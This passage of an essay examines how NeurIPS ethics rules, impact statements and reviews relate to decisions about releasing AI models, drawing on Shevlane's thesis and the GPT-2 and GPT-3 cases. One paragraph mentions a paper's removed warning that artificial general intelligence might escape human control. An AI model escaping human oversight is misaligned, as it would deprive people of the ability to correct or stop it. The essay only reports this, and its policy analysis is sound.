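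Domingos wrote in Quillette that he had suffered no formal professional consequences, but he was already retired, so his case is weak evidence either way. A survey asking researchers about projects they dropped, which could also test the impact statements, would be more useful if it were anonymous and included doctoral students. It would also have to ask what each project was, because ethics review should discourage building a system for tracking members of a minority, but not a study showing that such a system already works.

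NeurIPS could help authors working on sensitive subjects judge their risk of rejection more accurately by publishing, each year, the number of papers it rejects on ethical grounds, with short anonymous explanations. At present, authors have to guess from five main-track rejections, the latest from 2021, and NeurIPS has given a reason for only one of them.

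## Whether conference rules reach decisions to release models

Fear of rejection may change what researchers submit to NeurIPS, but the conference has much less influence over what they put online. A group could describe its model's dangers well enough to satisfy every reviewer and still release the weights.

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, compares three attempts to manage the risks of sharing AI research: GPT-2's staged release, OpenAI's handling of its successor GPT-3, and the NeurIPS ethics rules. The thesis is based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community. Shevlane concluded that OpenAI had tried to control who could use a risky model, while NeurIPS mostly tried to change how researchers thought and wrote about risk.

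### When authors can still change course

The table shows a common order of events for a machine-learning paper that comes with a trained model.

| Step | Who decides | What concern about harm can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the project and training the model | Authors and their employer | Almost everything |
| Writing the paper and its impact discussion | Authors | The text and the release plan |
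| Posting the preprint | Authors | How much to reveal, and when |
| Releasing code and weights | Authors and their employer | Who gets the model, and on what terms |
| Technical and ethics review | NeurIPS | The text, and any release the authors have postponed |
| Publication | NeurIPS and the authors | Final wording and links |

Authors write the impact discussion after training the model, usually close to the deadline. They often post the preprint around the time they submit the paper, and many release the code and weights with it. Ethics reviewers see the paper later, when other people may already have downloaded the model. The reviewers can ask for a better impact discussion, but nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

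Some groups wait until NeurIPS accepts their paper before releasing anything. In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS tells authors to provide public links to their code and data if their paper is accepted, so acceptance is a natural time to release them. An ethics reviewer's advice can reach these groups before the release, and this is the clearest way for the conference to affect it.

NeurIPS has chosen not to control the earlier steps. It allows preprints so that authors can establish the date of their work and share it quickly. After a rejection, authors have two weeks to choose to make the paper public on OpenReview, where it is marked as rejected. As written, that rule has no exception for papers rejected on ethical grounds.

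A scientific publisher can also try to delay the release of dangerous results. Shevlane recounts that in 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard and several colleagues, fearing that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb, arranged for the journal Physical Review to register new papers on nuclear fission but delay publishing them, so that researchers could keep the credit without revealing their results. The plan failed when a French team published the key result in Nature. A similar plan would be much harder in machine learning, because a dissenting team could post its paper on arXiv without finding another journal.

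### The GPT-3 paper and the GPT-3 model

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI gave outsiders access to it through an application programming interface (API). Customers sent text to OpenAI's servers and received the model's output, but not its weights.

An OpenAI staff member told Shevlane that the API began as an internal research tool, probably in early January 2020, about a month before NeurIPS announced its impact statements, and that colleagues soon saw it could be a product. OpenAI also delayed the paper because of concerns about artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as wide-ranging as a person's), but the staff member said the delay lasted only months and "doesn't really count".

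In the broader-impacts section of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, a preprint from May 2020, Brown, Mann, Ryder and colleagues chose to concentrate on harms. They had monitored forums where people discussed disinformation and computer fraud, and had found much discussion of misusing GPT-2 after its first release but no successful misuse since. Professional threat analysts had seen no change in the operations of well-funded groups, such as those backed by states. The team noted that a disinformation bot that wrote nonsense even 1% of the time would still need a person to check its output.

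"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports a test for gender bias. For 83% of the 388 occupations tested, the model was more likely to follow a mention of the occupation with a word for a man than with a word for a woman. The paper also compares the energy needed to train the model with the much smaller amount needed to run it, but does not discuss who should have access to the model.

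OpenAI did not release the weights, although the misuse findings could have supported a fairly open release. The team judged that low- and mid-skilled attackers posed no immediate threat, though it expected later models to interest them more. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for its decision in its API announcement of 11 June, updated that September: the API would help pay for its work, smaller organisations could not easily run such a large model, and OpenAI could respond more easily to misuse. Only the last reason closely matched the subject of the impact statement.

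OpenAI compared its decision to release GPT-3 through an API with its release of GPT-2. It wrote that malicious use is "difficult to prevent once a model is open sourced", whereas through the API it could approve customers and end their access. Before an application could go live, OpenAI asked how risky and open-ended it was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. These questions were much easier to answer than questions about GPT-3's effect on society because they concerned a particular product with known users.

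NeurIPS reviewers then assessed the paper. Its published broader-impact statement was 4,337 words long, about 26 times the conference average. It alone raised the mean statement length for the 35 language-processing papers from 223 words to 340, based on figures from Ashurst and colleagues.

NeurIPS (2020) published four reviews, all of which praised the discussion. One reviewer thought it could have made a great NeurIPS paper by itself, and another wanted more of it in the main text. None asked whether OpenAI should release the model, or to whom. One complained that hardly anyone outside a few large laboratories could reproduce the work. This difficulty was a scientific limitation, but it also allowed OpenAI to control access.

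The GPT-3 paper was one of three winners of the conference's best-paper award. According to NeurIPS (2020), the award committee considered, among other things, whether a paper accurately described its broader impact, and thought the GPT-3 paper's discussion might serve as an example to other researchers. The team presented the paper on 7 December, almost six months after customers had begun using the model, and NeurIPS had played no visible part in the decision to give them access.

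The staff member's account also complicates the praise. OpenAI wanted to avoid drawing attention to GPT-3's abilities, and the staff member described the result as "a really big, dull paper", full of graphs and interdisciplinary analysis. The paper's discussion of harms may still have been sincere, since thorough analysis can be both useful and dull. The plan to avoid attention failed because the API let people see what GPT-3 could do. In tweets that Shevlane collected, mentions of the model rose from almost none on 12 July to about 900 every three hours around 20 July.

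### Paper, code and weights

A project can be difficult to cover in a single impact statement because it produces several things, which can help different people. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, 2019) examines when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. The answer depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would discover the same thing anyway, in which case publication gives them little and may still help defenders.

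Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers had relied too heavily on the example of computer security, where, as EFF had also pointed out, vendors can fix flaws. Research on detection may help against machine-written lies, but their argument means that nobody should assume openness favours defence.

GPT-3 shows why it matters which part of a project researchers release. Shevlane cites estimates that training it took about 124 times as much computing as training GPT-2. The Brown students had copied GPT-2 with about $50,000 of computing, so at the same price a copy of GPT-3 would have cost around $6 million. A government or a large company could afford that and learn a lot from the paper, but a small-time fraudster would have needed the weights or an account with OpenAI.

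Publishing the GPT-3 paper while withholding the weights made some sense, at least as protection against fraudsters, but it did much less to slow rival laboratories. Leahy, who had once planned to release a copy of GPT-2, told Shevlane that researchers had widely considered it silly to keep making models bigger until GPT-3 showed how well this worked. He called that demonstration "potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone has done". Restricting access to the model through an API could not protect against this danger, because the idea was in the paper. A conference might in principle have objected to publishing the paper, but the preprint was already public.

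In 2020, NeurIPS did not require authors to separate the effects of releasing a model from those of publishing the paper. Its 2026 checklist comes closer because it has questions about both the work's possible effects and the safeguards authors have put in place for releasing a risky model. Authors could make their answers more useful by saying what each part of the release would give an attacker beyond what the paper provides.

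### How ethics reviewers handled dangerous methods

Ethics reviewers could raise the question of release with authors who had not yet decided, but in the examples Shevlane describes they mainly asked for different wording. One NeurIPS 2021 paper showed how to identify chess players from their style of play, and its authors implied that similar methods could identify people from other behaviour, such as writing. The program chairs required a fuller discussion of the ethics. The authors added a section arguing that it was wise to study such methods in a harmless setting before someone built them for a riskier one, and NeurIPS then accepted the paper. Shevlane considered the new argument an after-the-fact justification.

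Another 2021 paper described a way to steer the text that language models produce. An ethics reviewer objected that the authors were too optimistic about using AI to fight misleading content and had not acknowledged how hard the problem was. The authors added the reviewer's phrase "extremely complex socio-technical problem", which did not change how people could use the method, and NeurIPS accepted the paper.

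At ICLR, review made one statement less candid. In a reinforcement-learning paper, researchers had warned that artificial general intelligence might escape human control. A reviewer wanted them to address the specific implications of their own paper, and they replaced the warning with a sentence saying that they foresaw no negative social impact. The reviewer had a reasonable point about relevance, but the change left readers with an unexplained denial and removed a warning about a danger that no single paper creates.

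Shevlane took notes on only 14 papers and their reviews, so these cases can't show how often such things happen. They fit the larger set of public reviews that Liu and colleagues read, in which most recommendations were for additions. Better wording can sometimes affect how people use a method. A paper on reconstructing medical scans, for example, had to include a warning against using its technique on patients without further study. But developers have no obligation to read or follow such a warning.

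### The release clause in the Code of Ethics

NeurIPS now addresses release directly in its Code of Ethics, under which models with a high risk of misuse "should be released with necessary safeguards to allow for controlled use". The only safeguard it gives as an example is making users agree to a code of conduct before they get access.

NeurIPS leaves authors to judge whether a model is high-risk and how strong the safeguards should be. The group with the depression detector could ask users to tick a box promising not to screen strangers, but an insurer could tick it and download the weights. The group could instead check each applicant and send the weights only to clinics. That would exclude most insurers, but the group would have to rely on the clinics to keep the file secure. Or the group could run the model on its own server, watch for suspicious requests and cut off anyone who broke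 the rules. This option would give the group the most control, but a small academic group might not be able to afford it.

The clause is in a list of measures that NeurIPS "proposes", so it is weaker than the Code's ban on circulating work that facilitates illegal activity. In the same list, NeurIPS encourages openness. It says researchers who release their work should provide what outsiders need to examine it, including code and weights, and every paper should contain enough information for others to reproduce its results.

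A cautious group can satisfy both requirements. NeurIPS accepts a description of the code or the computing resources as one way to support reproduction, so authors don't always have to publish the weights. But it doesn't say which requirement takes priority when a description isn't enough. One reviewer complained about GPT-3's reproducibility, and authors may face similar pressure because technical reviewers have good scientific reasons to ask for more.

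One penalty for violating the Code is withdrawing a paper's published status, which might deter a student who needs the publication to get a job. It would matter much less to a company whose product already had customers, and people who had downloaded the weights would still have them. The conference's published counts of ethical rejections predate the Code, so they can't show whether this clause has changed any releases.

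### Who controls a release

The organisation that trains a model decides first whether to release it, and its decision usually matters most. Shevlane found that company laboratories had more control over publication than anyone else in AI research. They could tell their employees to wait, and their large models were expensive for others to copy. NeurIPS covered far more papers but could not reject many of them without upsetting its community.

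| | GPT-2's staged release | GPT-3's API | NeurIPS ethics rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the organiser controlled | When each size came out | Who used the model, and for what | Acceptance and wording of papers |
| Main evidence about risk | Signs of misuse and outside studies | Customers' actual use and outside studies | Authors' predictions and reviewers' expertise |
| Could it reverse a decision? | No, once the weights were public | Yes, by ending access | Yes for a paper, but not for copies of a model |

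In deciding what to release, OpenAI could also draw on experience that people writing impact statements rarely have. When it gradually released CLIP, a model for classifying images, its staff were surprised to find people using it to help generate images. They considered this when deciding whether to release larger versions. Someone asked to predict the uses of an image classifier might easily have missed that one. OpenAI also learned through its API that users of a storytelling application were creating sexual stories involving children.

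The API also had drawbacks. In September 2020 OpenAI had tens of thousands of applicants to its academic programme but was admitting very few. Outside researchers therefore needed the company's permission to examine its product. Academics had made a similar complaint about GPT-2. OpenAI also earned money from the applications it was supposed to police, so cutting off a profitable customer would hurt its business.

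In a later comment to a US government agency on open model weights, OpenAI wrote that it "again faced the question of how to release" a model when it built GPT-3, which was more capable than GPT-2, and this time chose the API. Other companies also became less open. Shevlane noted that by 2022 many large laboratories were keeping language models private without publicly explaining why, although OpenAI's explanation for withholding GPT-2 in 2019 had caused an uproar.

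In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS sets conditions for papers but does not require developers to show the conference a model before releasing it. The Partnership on AI's deployment guidance is voluntary.

### Do the rules miss the main risk?

Shevlane largely doubts that conference review can catch dangerous abilities, because conferences judge papers one at a time and these abilities build up over many papers. Researchers published the standard method for training neural networks in 1986, but its importance became clear only after decades of other advances and much more computing power. No impact statement could reasonably have covered what followed. Conferences are also often most eager to publish the papers that add most to AI's abilities, such as the GPT-3 paper, which won an award. An AI safety researcher agreed with Shevlane that, roughly speaking, the most dangerous papers would often be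 the best ones.

This argument is convincing for powerful general-purpose models, but less so for other kinds of harm. With a dataset of faces collected without consent, or a program designed to identify members of a minority, the danger may come from a single project, so ethics reviewers can ask for a specific change and authors can often make it. Whether NeurIPS misses the main risk therefore depends partly on which risks someone considers most serious.

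Shevlane also suggested that AI development might be safer if companies kept more of their methods secret and governments regulated their products. This would give companies a lot of power, and Shevlane acknowledged that neither they nor governments might deserve the necessary trust. Shevlane joined DeepMind while finishing the thesis and disclosed the conflict of interest. The evidence about conference rules doesn't depend on the proposal.

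A more hopeful view is that the rules matter because some researchers who follow them will later decide whether to release models. Dario Amodei, the last author listed on the GPT-3 paper, now runs Anthropic, another leading AI laboratory. A doctoral student who has to explain a model's dangers at NeurIPS may later ask better questions when a company is deciding whether to release one. Shevlane found that the 2021 organisers wanted to educate researchers in this way, and cared more about prompting them to reflect than about stopping papers.

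GPT-3 is poor evidence for this view, because OpenAI was already studying misuse before NeurIPS asked for impact statements. The award may have encouraged other authors to follow its example, but most of them had no team of policy researchers to help. Shevlane did not try to measure whether the rules changed how researchers thought about risk over time.

Interviews with people who now approve releases could test whether conference rules influence those decisions, especially if interviewees could name a safeguard they first considered while writing an impact statement or answering an ethics reviewer. It would be easier to start with academic groups that withhold model weights until their papers are accepted. Researchers could compare the release plans in these groups' submissions with what they later released, and check whether groups that received ethics reviews added restrictions more often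 than similar groups that did not.
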